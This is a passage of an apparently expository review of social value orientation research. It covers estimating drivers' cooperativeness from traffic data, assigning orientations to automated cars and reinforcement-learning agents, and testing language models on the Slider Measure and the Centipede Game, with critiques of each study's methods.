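| Model | Relative error | Reduction from the row above |
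|---|---|---|
| Single-agent baseline | 1.0 | – |
| Game with selfish drivers (φ = 0°) | 0.947 | 5% |
| Game with the best fixed φ | 0.821 | 13% |
| Game with φ estimated over time | 0.753 | 8% |

The article's headline figure, a 25% reduction in error, compares the last row with the first. In the baseline model, each driver plans as if the other cars were moving obstacles that will keep to their lanes, so some of the improvement comes from treating traffic as a game. Estimating φ reduces the error by about 20% compared with the selfish game. The improvement is also smaller when measured in metres, because a 25% fall in mean squared error is a fall of about 13% in the typical distance (the root mean square) between the predicted and actual positions.

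Giving a model an extra adjustable number usually improves its fit, whatever the number stands for. The best fixed φ can differ between encounters, and the φ estimated over time can also change within each one. The comparison did not include a selfish model with a different adjustable number, such as how hurried each driver is, and that model might have improved just as much. The researchers also learned the rewards from NGSIM, so the test does not show how well the method would work on other kinds of road.

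### Personality or situation

Schwarting and colleagues say they estimate other drivers' "personality and driving style", and MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Predicting people's driving personalities*, presents the method as a way to classify drivers' "social personalities". The researchers justify using SVO partly on the grounds that about half of people test as prosocial and about 40% as individualistic. But none of the drivers on Highway 101 took a test, and φ behaves quite differently from a test score.

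In the merge the article describes in most detail, both drivers look selfish after two seconds, and the driver in the main lane leaves too little room for the other car. By five seconds she has dropped back, and her estimated φ is more prosocial. Once the other car is in, she closes the gap and looks selfish again. By contrast, scores on the Slider Measure are fairly stable over months. In the Dutch study that Frei and colleagues cite, the correlation between waves was at least 0.66 over six months.

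A driver with a stable preference can still behave differently from moment to moment, because the disadvantage of leaving a gap may be small at one moment and large at the next. The reward model is supposed to account for this. If the rewards and the game were both right, φ would stay the same while the driver's behaviour changed. But φ changes, and letting it change improves the predictions. Either people's concern for one another shifts within seconds, or φ is making up for something missing from the model.

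The study's other main finding also suggests that a driver's situation affects the estimate. Merging drivers looked more competitive than drivers already on the highway, a difference that would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The two groups may differ a little, for instance if one includes more people on short local trips. But everyone who merges at a ramp is soon in the main lane while someone else merges, so the difference is much more likely to come from the situation than from merging drivers being more competitive people.

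### What else could produce the same path

During an encounter, the method fits a driver by adjusting only φ, so anything else that makes her drive differently from the model's predictions will also affect the estimate. Suppose the model assigns a value of 2 to the time a motorway driver loses by braking, and 4 to the merging driver's gain. It then predicts that the motorway driver will give way if her φ is above 26.6°.

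Suppose she is late, and her time matters three times as much to her as the model assumes. Her real cost is 6, so she keeps going even if she gives the other driver's reward the same weight as her own. The estimate puts her below 26.6°, though her true angle is 45°. Tripling her own reward has the same effect as dividing tan φ by three, so she would look like someone at 18.4°.

Fear causes the opposite error. If a driver brakes because she thinks the other car will pull out regardless, she may be acting purely for her own safety, but a model that underestimates the danger will still put her above 26.6°. Decomposed games remove this ambiguity by giving the other person no move to make, but on the road the other driver always has one. The equilibrium calculation assumes that each driver correctly anticipates the other's path. There is some evidence against that assumption. In *Driver-Pedestrian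 Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, Kalantari and colleagues (2023) found that drivers and pedestrians do not behave as the equilibrium predicts.

If being in a hurry scales all of a driver's own rewards equally, it can pull the estimated angle towards 0° but not below it. An error in the relative weights of those rewards can make the estimate negative. For example, a merging driver might accelerate hard and cut in close, which in the model reduces her comfort and safety somewhat and leaves the driver behind even worse off. If the model undervalues the time she saves, the manoeuvre seems to harm her overall. The best-fitting angle may then be negative, as if she wanted the other driver to lose, when she may only have been worried about running out of lane.

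Rules and customs about who goes first cause a similar problem. Unless the reward model includes them, a driver who always obeys them will look prosocial when the other car has priority and selfish when she does.

These confusions may not matter much for a car that only needs to predict the next few seconds, because a φ that combines preference, hurry and caution can still be a useful summary of how likely someone is to give way. The confusions do matter when the estimate is used in a new situation, where a driver who yielded from fear may not yield again. They also matter for studying how orientations are distributed in a population from observed movement instead of laboratory tests, which Schwarting and colleagues hope will be possible.

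### Estimators since 2019

Later researchers have tried to separate some of these influences. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) describes each driver by hidden weights on three personal objectives and a hidden SVO category, one of four. Two drivers with the same personal weights can then respond differently to a car on the ramp. The model represents urgency and orientation separately, but several combinations of the two may still fit a short recording of one merge. A longer recording could help, since someone in a hurry will probably also drive fast when nobody is nearby.

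*SocialDriveGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating traffic scenarios, raises two further objections to a single angle. First, a scale that runs only from self to other can confuse a reckless driver, who cares little about either person's safety, with a selfish one, who cares a great deal about his own. Second, a driver can guess that the person in the next lane wants to be safe and comfortable, but usually not where he is going or how soon he needs to be there. Her concern for him can therefore cover only what she can infer, whereas a formula that includes his whole reward assumes she knows his goals too.

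Most estimators still let φ change from moment to moment. *SocialTraj* (2025) combines inverse reinforcement learning with a mechanism that weights the most informative parts of a car's recent movement more heavily. In its example, taken from NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80, a car travelling at about 16 metres per second starts to move into a lane occupied by a car travelling at about 7. Both drivers begin with φ near 0°. After about a second the faster car brakes sharply, which the paper interprets as a partial shift towards cooperation. But a driver closing on slower traffic at 9 metres per second has good reason to brake regardless of how she weighs the other driver's outcome.

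Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, use SVO to infer whether a driver intends to yield to a car changing lanes or to pass it first. They call SVO a stable personality trait, but recalculate it every tenth of a second with a much simpler formula:

φ = arctan(distance the other car has just moved forward / distance the driver's own car has just moved forward)

Over such a short interval, this is just the ratio of the two cars' speeds. Two drivers travelling side by side at the same speed both get 45°, the angle of an ideal prosocial person, even if neither has noticed the other. A driver stuck in a queue beside a moving lane gets 90°, the angle of a perfect altruist.

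The formula can also put drivers in the wrong order. In one simulated example, the automated car is moving at 30 metres per second and the driver who will yield approaches at 42, which gives her a starting angle of 35.5°. In the other, the driver who will pass approaches at 40 and starts at a higher angle, 36.9°. The angle becomes informative only once the yielding driver slows down, and by then her speed already shows that she is yielding.

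Wang and colleagues trained their model on 36 lane-change conflicts from Highway 101, each lasting about six seconds. The other driver yielded in 16 of them and passed first in 20. The researchers labelled the cases partly by who went first and partly by the SVO values themselves. They report that yielding drivers had more prosocial orientations, but the labels and the formula would both produce that result even if the drivers' preferences did not differ.

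The estimate of yielding may still be useful. Wang and colleagues added it to a lane-changing program that learns by trial and error, and tested the program in 5,000 simulated runs. It collided in 7.5% of them, compared with 14.8% for the best of five programs without the estimate. But the estimate also used the cars' relative speed, acceleration and distance, so the comparison does not show what SVO contributed. Because the surrounding cars followed standard traffic formulas, the test also could not show whether φ reflects anyone's preferences. The collision rate is still high for automated driving, especially since the program was tested on the same scenario it had trained on.

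*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) pointed out that the field lacked a measure of drivers' social preferences that works across traffic situations. The estimators from 2025 are not such a measure. They produce an angle for one encounter, and the results do not show whether a driver with a high angle in one merge also has one in the next.

### Drivers who took a test

The most direct check would be to give drivers the Slider Measure and then watch them drive. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, came close by connecting a driving simulator to a room where pedestrians could walk across a virtual road. They noted that research on SVO in automated driving was based on the idea that people's orientations affect who gives way, and that as far as they knew nobody had tested this idea.

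The researchers paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians and recorded 1,279 encounters. The car was between three and seven seconds away when the pedestrian got the signal to step up to the kerb. Half the crossing points had zebra markings, which in Britain give pedestrians priority. They told everyone to imagine being late for an important meeting, so differences in urgency should have been smaller than on a real road.

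The difference between the pair's SVO scores did not predict who went first (p = 0.74). Each extra second multiplied the odds that the pedestrian crossed first by about 6.4, and removing the zebra markings divided those odds by about 160. The same drivers faced both kinds of crossing, so an estimator that did not account for priority rules would have given them far more prosocial scores at zebra crossings than at unmarked ones.

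Orientation may still have had some effect. Pedestrians who scored higher than their driver took about 0.2 seconds longer to step off the kerb for every 10° of difference (p = 0.04). At crossings without markings, pedestrians went first more often when the driver had the higher score, but this could easily be due to chance. The main result is also uncertain enough to allow for a moderate effect, since a 10° difference might lower the odds of the pedestrian going first by a third or raise them by 70%.

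The study also may not have been able to detect an effect of orientation. It included no individualistic or competitive people, and an effect is hard to find when orientation varies little. The average score was about 53° for both drivers and pedestrians, close to the boundary for altruists, whom other studies hardly ever find. Perhaps the sample was very unusual, or something went wrong in the scoring. The analysis also used only the difference between the driver's and pedestrian's scores, which treats a pair of altruists like a pair of selfish people, although an automated car would need to estimate the driver's own score.

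A later survey, *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), gave the Slider Measure to 947 drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia. It asked how likely they would be to break the speed limit on various roads, but did not observe their driving. Their scores were more typical, averaging 28° to 30°. Speeding saves the driver time and puts other people at risk, so one might expect prosocial drivers to speed less everywhere.

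The results varied by location. In the West Midlands, people who habitually ignored speed limits were more likely to say they would speed, but this link was weaker among those with higher SVO scores, whereas in Athens it was stronger. Valencia, with only 118 drivers, showed few clear patterns. The researchers suggest that some prosocial drivers may try to fit in with the traffic around them instead of keeping to the limit, although they did not measure what drivers thought others were doing.

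In the West Midlands and Athens, drivers who more often let pedestrians cross or helped others to overtake were also more likely to say they would speed. If this pattern holds on real roads, designers of automated cars should not assume that a driver who gives way will be considerate in other respects.

### Telling the explanations apart

Separating these explanations would require observing the same drivers many times under different conditions. Researchers could first record each driver on an empty road to learn how much she values her own time and comfort. They could then put her in the same traffic in two roles, merging and driving in the main lane. If φ reflects a stable preference, people who score high in one role should also score high in the other, even if the average differs between the roles.

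In a simulator, researchers could also change one influence at a time. Paying drivers for an early arrival would raise the value of their own time without changing their concern for others. Moving the priority markings would change who should go first without changing the cars' positions or speeds. Researchers could also fit φ with several plausible reward models and discard any ranking of drivers that depended on the choice of model.

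The most informative change would be to vary how much time the other driver stands to lose. Suppose the driver on the motorway knows that the car on the ramp will stop if she does not let it in. In some trials its driver would lose two seconds by stopping, and in others twenty, while she would lose the same amount by braking in both. If she cares about the other driver, she should give way more often when twenty seconds are at stake. If she brakes out of habit or fear, the difference should not affect how often she gives way. This setup is close to a decomposed game, and her choices could be compared directly with her Slider score.

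## Setting the orientation of vehicles and other learning agents

The designers of an automated car decide what its software tries to maximise, so they can give it any orientation they like. This is an assigned orientation. Language models usually get theirs through a prompt, while vehicles and other learning agents get theirs through a reward, normally with the formula for u:

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

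The formula was made for a choice that affects one stranger, but a vehicle shares the road with many. A designer therefore has to decide which other road users count, how close they must be, and whether to add up their rewards or average them. The designer must also choose φ or find a way to adjust it during training.

### Swapping places at an intersection

The simplest approach is for each car to weigh the reward of one other car at a time. *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2019) does this at a simulated four-way intersection. A central coordinator assigns time slots to arriving cars, first come, first served. It then compares each car with the next one in the queue and swaps them if that raises u for both. A car's reward is the negative of its waiting time.

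Suppose a swap would delay the first car by 2 seconds and save the second 5 seconds. The first car accepts if 5 sin φ exceeds 2 cos φ, which is true when φ is above about 22°. At 45°, it accepts every swap that shortens the pair's combined wait.

The researchers ran 25 simulations with 12 cars each. The average wait was 5.25 seconds without swaps and 4.94 seconds with every car at 0°. It fell to 4.43 seconds with a random mix of 0°, 30° and 45°, and to 4.07 with every car at 45°. Swapping helps even selfish cars because some swaps cost nothing. A car turning left may have to wait for another car to cross its path anyway, so it loses no time by letting the next car in the queue go first. (The published rule requires both cars to gain, so the simulation presumably allowed ties.)

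Cars at 0° gained more from swapping than the others, but the average wait is shortest when every car is at 45°. If owners could choose the setting, each would have a reason to pick 0°, so the choice itself looks like a social dilemma.

Buckman and colleagues also assume that the coordinator can observe a human driver's φ and that it never changes, which no current method of estimating φ from movement can guarantee. The coordinator also has no information about which way human drivers will turn, so it has to keep every path clear for them. Their slots therefore take up more of the intersection, so swaps tend to favour automated cars. With everyone at 45°, some human drivers waited longer than they would have without swaps.

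### Learning how much weight to give the neighbours

In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) took more cars into account and had a program adjust φ. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and gradually favours those that bring more reward. They aimed to simulate realistic traffic, starting with 10 to 40 cars on the road.

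In their version, "others' reward" is the average reward of all vehicles within a fixed radius. As printed, the formula counts a car as one of its own neighbours, so with one other car nearby, a φ of 90° would give the two cars equal weight, as 45° does in the formula for u.

Averaging the other cars' rewards gives each car's reward less weight as the number of cars grows, as in the group games described earlier. A car with a fixed φ would therefore give way less readily in heavy traffic, where giving way often matters most. Adding the rewards instead of averaging them would avoid this.

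The program draws each car's φ from a bell curve, and training alternates between two steps. First, the cars learn to maximise the mixed reward at their current φ. The program then estimates how changing the curve's average or spread would affect the mean reward of all the cars, which the designer has chosen as the group's goal, and adjusts the curve to raise that reward.

The table shows the percentage of cars that reached their destination in each of five traffic scenes.

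| Scene | Selfish cars | Learned φ | Neighbours' reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 70.8 | 73.7 | 65.7 |
| Intersection | 60.5 | 79.0 | 66.8 |
| Tollgate | 82.9 | 86.1 | 57.3 |
| Bottleneck | 72.4 | 79.7 | 71.6 |
| Parking lot | 61.1 | 65.0 | 6.3 |

Learning φ helped most at the intersection, where selfish cars rushed into the middle and blocked one another. Rewarding cars only for their neighbours' results was usually worse than leaving them selfish, and in the parking lot almost none arrived. When the researchers rewarded each car for the average result of all the cars, none arrived in any scene. With so many cars, one car's actions barely change the average, so the software could not learn which actions had helped.

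Some of the improvement may not come from φ. Peng and colleagues also drew φ from a narrow range around 0°, which should make the cars almost selfish. These cars did 10 percentage points better than the selfish ones at the intersection and 8 points worse at the roundabout. Chance or other features of the training method can apparently shift the results by about as much as most of the gains in the table.

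### Mixed and uniform groups

A designer who controls many agents can give them all the same orientation or different ones. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) compares these options in two simulated social dilemmas. In HarvestPatch, agents eat apples that grow back only while others remain nearby, so eating the last apple in a patch destroys the patch permanently. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns nothing. In both games, agents can also give up 1 point to take 50 away from another agent.

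The researchers gave each agent a target angle instead of using the formula for u. They compared this target with the angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The further apart the two angles are, the more reward the agent loses. Other things being equal, an agent with a 45° target therefore does best when its reward equals the others' average, whereas 45° in the formula for u favours the largest total reward. Agents also keep their own reward in full, so even one with a 90° target gains something from eating an apple.

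Each population had 30 agents, and a new group of five played each 1,000-step episode. For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations and 80 mixed ones, in which the angles varied around an average with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. In the table, an equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
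|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total but shared it very unequally. They all had the same reason to leave the apples to others, so training turned a few of them into eaters while the rest did the unrewarded work. The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided most of this inequality and, in Cleanup, also earned more than three times as much.

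McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, and the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones in both games. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed groups may have succeeded because of their average angle. The table includes both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°, where they did about equally well. The best evidence that diversity itself helps is that a wider spread of angles went with higher median earnings in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, though this pattern did not appear in Cleanup.

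The assigned angles affected behaviour in sensible ways. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with higher angles left more of the last apples uneaten and kept further from the others, so fewer agents drew on the same patch. They also cleaned more of the river and started before the apples had run out. Overall, though, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their settings implied.

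Agents can also differ in ways that hardly matter, such as taking different paths to the same apple. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) defines meaningful diversity as differences that affect outcomes for the whole group, and reports that a mixture of orientations produces it. These differences are hard to measure in a way that works for every game, because what counts as a contribution depends on the task.

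All these methods assume that an agent knows the others' rewards. A simulation can easily provide them, but competing car makers have no reason to tell one another what their vehicles maximise. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learned to predict its own reward from what happened to it, then used what it had learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw happen to them. In a version of Cleanup with five agents, this worked about as well as seeing the true rewards.

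Their most productive agents saw the true rewards and gained whenever the others' average reward rose. They collected about 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Other agents estimated the rewards and were penalized for inequality. They collected about 12% fewer apples, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. A designer who wants agents to share the work may need a separate term for equality, because a high φ alone can leave nearly all of it to a few.

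The prediction works less well when agents value things differently. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the others could not detect the difference. Those two ended up with about as many apples as everyone else, but this also happened when agents had access to the true rewards.

### Altruistic cars at a bottleneck

Automated cars will share the road with human drivers for a long time, so their designers also need to know how selfish drivers will respond to considerate cars. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of motorway where an off-ramp comes soon after an on-ramp. Drivers in the outer lane who are going straight on can stay there, among the cars joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Moving over slows the cars in the inner lane and obstructs those trying to exit. In the cases the model covers, too many selfish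 drivers move over.

The researchers then replace some of these drivers with automated cars under a central controller, which tries to minimise everyone's total delay. In their main example, total delay doesn't change until about 60% of the cars are altruistic, then falls to its minimum at about 70% and stays there. The next table shows why for 100 cars in the outer lane that are going straight on.

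| Altruistic cars | Altruistic cars that stay | Selfish drivers who stay | All who stay | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | As before |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 | As before |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | As before |
| 65 | 65 | 0 | 65 | Lower |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | Lowest |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 70 | Lowest |

With no altruistic cars, 60 drivers stay in the outer lane because the two lanes are then equally slow. If 30 altruistic cars all stay, some selfish drivers move over to avoid the crowding until the lanes are equally slow again. Above 60 altruistic cars, no selfish drivers remain in the outer lane to make room, and each further altruistic car that stays reduces total delay. Beyond 70, the controller lets the extra cars move over.

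In Wang, He and Li's model, everyone's delay is the same as before while total delay is flat. The selfish drivers cancel out the altruism in this range but gain nothing from it, although Wang, He and Li say they exploit the altruistic cars. The selfish drivers do gain between 60 and 70, when the inner lane gets faster and the altruistic cars that stay in the outer lane lose time. Above 70, the altruistic cars' average delay starts to fall again, once some of them can use the faster lane.

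A small trial of altruistic cars on such a road could therefore find no benefit, even if more of these cars would help. Raising φ would not help, because the cars in the trial are already fully altruistic.

In a second version of the model, the cars have no central controller, and each weighs its own delay against the extra delay it adds to the total. Because that total includes the car's own delay, an angle of 90° gives everyone equal weight, as 45° does in the formula for u. An angle of 45° in this version corresponds to about 27° in that formula. A designer who copied an angle from one model to the other would get a car that weighs others' delay quite differently.

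When drivers and automated cars have several orientations, total delay can go through several flat stretches, each followed by a drop, as the share of automated cars rises. In one comparison, delay began to fall when about 65% of the cars were automated if each group had a single orientation, but only at about 75% with several. Partly altruistic cars never brought total delay down to its minimum, however many there were.

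The exact percentages depend on the road and the traffic. The researchers fitted the model to simulated traffic, and it predicted new simulations closely, but they note that it suits free-flowing roads better than ones where queues form, which is a serious limitation for a model of bottlenecks. Whatever the exact numbers, the flat stretch will appear wherever selfish drivers can easily take the option that altruistic cars give up.

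### A second axis

Each of these designs describes a car's attitude with one angle. *SocialDriveGen*, the system for generating traffic scenarios, adds a second number because one angle can confuse a reckless driver with a selfish one, and because drivers rarely know where others are going. It splits a driver's reward into two parts. One covers safety, comfort and ordinary good driving, such as keeping to a lane and a steady speed. The other covers the driver's current goal, such as completing a lane change. The total is

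λ × (cos φ × own safety and comfort + sin φ × the other's safety and comfort) + own goal

The formula leaves out the other driver's goal, so nobody has to guess it. The new number, λ, sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with reaching the goal. Suppose cutting in is worth 3 to a driver but reduces safety by 4 for her and by 4 for the driver behind. If she is selfish, with φ at 0°, she holds back when λ is 1, because 3 − 4 is negative. If she is also reckless, with λ at 0.3, she goes ahead, because 3 − 0.3 × 4 is positive.

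The researchers tested five settings on scenarios from recorded traffic. In "close encounters", two cars would have collided in less than four seconds on their current course.

| λ | φ | Close encounters | Goal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| 1 | −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.1% | 0.69 |

Lowering λ greatly increased the goal reward, as expected when safety and comfort count for less. The evidence that φ controls aggressiveness is much weaker. All the percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests there were only 55 scenarios. If so, the competitive setting of −45° produced three more close encounters than the selfish one, and the prosocial setting produced two fewer.

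The extra number, λ, also makes it harder to infer a driver's orientation from how she drives. In the example above, a competitive driver with φ at −45° and λ at 1 would cut in just as the reckless one does, because the other driver's loss counts as her gain. To tell them apart, an observer would need to see both in another situation, such as one where only the driver herself is in danger. Someone setting the numbers has to decide which rewards count as goals, and cannot take λ from the usual tests of social value orientation because they don't measure anything like it.

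The two numbers are also not fully independent. Increasing φ from 0° towards 90° makes a driver care more about the other driver's safety and less about her own, while her goal keeps its full weight. At 90°, she would give no weight to her own safety. A designer who wants a car to be careful with everyone would do better to set separate weights for its own safety and other people's.

In *SocialDriveGen*, a considerate driver counts only the other car's safety, comfort and steady driving, and not the other driver's goal. Leaving out the goal makes less sense where it is obvious. For example, a driver on a slip road needs to join the motorway, and a considerate driver might let them in for that reason.

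Some designers make simulated cars drive inconsiderately to test whether automated vehicles can cope with them. In *Generative Modeling of Adversarial Lane-Change Scenario*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) move φ towards −90° to make simulated cars more aggressive. Very few real drivers are close to that angle, so the researchers also reward the cars for driving like the people in recorded traffic.

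### Failures to look for

Average delays can hide the fact that selfish drivers gain at the expense of considerate cars, as they do in the bottleneck model between 60% and 70%. Designers should therefore report results separately for cars with an assigned orientation and for everyone else. They should also test the cars among drivers who can learn. Peng and colleagues had a simple fixed program drive some of the cars, and found that their own cars coped better with this than cars trained to be selfish. But a fixed program cannot learn that a certain kind of car always gives way, as people who meet it every morning might.

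A car can also yield too much. In Buckman and colleagues' method, a car that gives up its place is next compared with the following car in the queue, and it may have to yield again. Suppose each swap delays a car at 45° by 2 seconds and saves the other car 3 seconds. Every swap is worthwhile, but after ten of them the car has lost 20 seconds, and the rule doesn't limit the number of swaps. The rule also ignores the delay to anyone stuck behind the yielding car. Designers can detect excessive yielding by checking the longest waits as well as the average, and could prevent it by limiting how much time one car can lose.

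Too much yielding can be dangerous as well as slow. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and in line with what other road users expect. A car that stops for others when it has priority may raise their reward in the formula, but the driver behind will not expect it to stop. A useful test is to count how often a car gives way when it has priority.

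Finally, the person who loses time may not have chosen the setting. When the driver on the motorway slows to let someone in, she gives up a second or two of her own time, but when an automated car does it, its passengers lose that time because of a decision by the manufacturer or the road authority. Letting passengers choose φ would respect their wishes, but the intersection study suggests that many would have a reason to choose 0°.

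Another possibility is to share the burden over many journeys. Mohamed and colleagues tried this in a game where at least three of five agents must each give up 1 point to open a door, and every agent waiting at the door then gets 10. When the agents had no record of past rounds, the same ones gave up points every time. When each agent kept a running record of who had been ahead, they shared the burden, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total because they had no signal for whose turn it was. The central controller in the bottleneck model could avoid that problem by deciding which cars take the slow lane each day. Even then, a passenger on the way to hospital would gain little from an arrangement that evens out over a year.

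## Measuring and assigning a language model's orientation

A language model can take a test of social value orientation much as a person can. Researchers put the test's choices in a prompt and score the model's answers to get its elicited orientation. They can also assign an orientation by telling the model which one to act on. An elicited score might show how a model treats people when nobody has told it how to. Assigning an orientation shows whether the model can follow an instruction to be generous or selfish. A model may follow such instructions well without having any settled orientation of its own.

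### Early scores

In *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assigned orientations to eight models, including GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, and measured how closely their choices matched. They asked each model to describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive" values, then told it to pretend to be that person and had it answer the six main items of the Slider Measure ten times. Nearly all the models came close to the target when told to be prosocial, and most did worse when told to be competitive or altruistic. The researchers suggest that safety training discourages competitive answers and that balanced choices need less reasoning.

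The scoring method may also have contributed. A model's score was 60 minus the distance in degrees between its SVO angle and a target angle, which was 57.15° for altruistic, 45° for prosocial, 0° for individualistic and −12.04° for competitive. A model that ignored its instructions and chose the middle of every line would always have an angle of 22.6°. It would score about 38 for being prosocial and 37 for being individualistic, but only 25 for being altruistic or competitive.

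Some answers were simple mistakes. In one published example, a model playing an altruist chose 85 coins for itself and 50 for the other person, then explained that it was giving the other person 85.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests on language models, reports that SVO tests "predominantly" find prosocial tendencies. It cites a single source for this, apparently the same study, in which the researchers had told the models which type to be. That is weak evidence about how models answer by default. The review also warns that models tend to give socially desirable answers to questionnaires and that question format distorts their answers.

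### The Centipede Game

Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, treated the two tasks separately and compared the models with people who had taken the same test and played the same game, the Centipede Game. In this game, two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points. On each turn, a player can either take three quarters of the pot and end the game, or pass, which adds 40 points to the pot and gives the other player the next turn.

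| Step | Who decides | A's points if they take | B's points if they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

The game has two versions, which differ in what happens if B passes at step 6. In the "zero-end" version both players get nothing, and in the "fair-end" version they get 140 points each. A selfish B takes at step 6 in either version, because taking gives B 180 points. A selfish A who expects this takes at step 5, a selfish B who expects that takes at step 4, and so on back to the start. Two selfish players who reason this way finish with 30 and 10 points.

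Prosocial players have a reason to keep passing for longer. If A is certain that B will take at step 2, then by passing at step 1 A gives up 10 points and B gains 50. Under the preference-angle formula, this is worthwhile for A if A's angle is above 11.3°. The same calculation gives thresholds of 23.2° at step 2, 29.1° at step 3, 32.5° at step 4 and 34.7° at step 5, so people with higher angles should tend to stop later. If B passes at step 6 with the fair ending, B gives up 40 points and A gains 80, which is worthwhile above 26.6°. With the zero ending, passing leaves both players with nothing, so a prosocial B has even more reason to take than a selfish one.

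Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) report the human data in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. They recruited 164 people for the zero-end game and 162 for the fair-end game, and paid them according to their choices. Participants took the Slider Measure, passed a comprehension test and played two rounds with different partners. In the zero-end game, play most often stopped at the second or third step, and the chance of taking rose by about 12 percentage points per step. In the fair-end game, the chance of taking stayed at around 20%, and many pairs reached the equal split.

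Orientation made a modest difference to when pairs stopped. Counting the final split as step 7, pairs with no prosocial player stopped at step 2.92 on average, pairs with one at 3.20 and pairs with two at 3.43. People who never passed typically scored 3° or 4° lower on the Slider Measure than people who passed at least once. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and everyone took the test before the game, which may have influenced how they played.

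### Eight models take the test

The eight models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its smaller Mini and Nano versions, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (9B and 27B). Saponara and colleagues turned off reasoning, the intermediate text many models write before they answer, and had each model reply with a single character.

Before a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it calculates a probability for every candidate. The researchers read these probabilities directly, so a single query could show that a model gives option 1 a probability of 70% and option 2 a probability of 30%. Estimating this from the model's answers alone would take dozens of repeated queries. They recorded only the five most likely candidates, though each Slider item has nine options. They also asked about each item separately and treated the answers as independent, whereas a person can remember earlier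 choices and balance them.

The models received two kinds of prompt. The "blinded" prompt tells the model it is a participant in an experiment and asks it to make the choice it most prefers. The "unblinded" prompt tells the model it is an expert on human decisions and asks it to predict what a participant would choose. Scores were somewhat higher on average with the unblinded prompt. The difference was small for most models, but with the options in their standard order, the unblinded prompt moved GPT-5.4 from a self-interested score to a prosocial one.

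That shift does not prove that GPT-5.4's preferences are unstable, because the prompts contain different questions. A selfish person may correctly predict that others will be generous. Still, neither prompt tests how the model would treat someone in its ordinary work. A researcher who reported only one result would mislead readers about GPT-5.4.

Reversing the order of the nine options is a cleaner check because the allocations stay the same. It lowered scores on average, most clearly for Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, but raised GPT-5.4's score. Working through the six items shows how much a preference for early options could affect scores.

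| How the model answers | Score, standard order | Score, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 30.5° | 14.7° |
| Maximises its own points, picks the first option if tied | 7.8° | −7.8° |

A model that always picked the first option would count as prosocial when the options were in the standard order and individualistic when the order was reversed. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias and GPT-4o had little or none.

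The order of options can affect a model's choices even when the model takes the payoffs into account. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments. The models ranked investments consistently, but how strongly they favoured an option could change when it was moved or when a plainly worse third option was added. These effects changed the models' choices only when they were close to indifferent. On the Slider Measure, a model that maximises its own payoff and one that maximises the total payoff would each be indifferent on one item. If each picked the first option there, reversing the order would lower the selfish model's score but raise the other's from about 37° to 53°.

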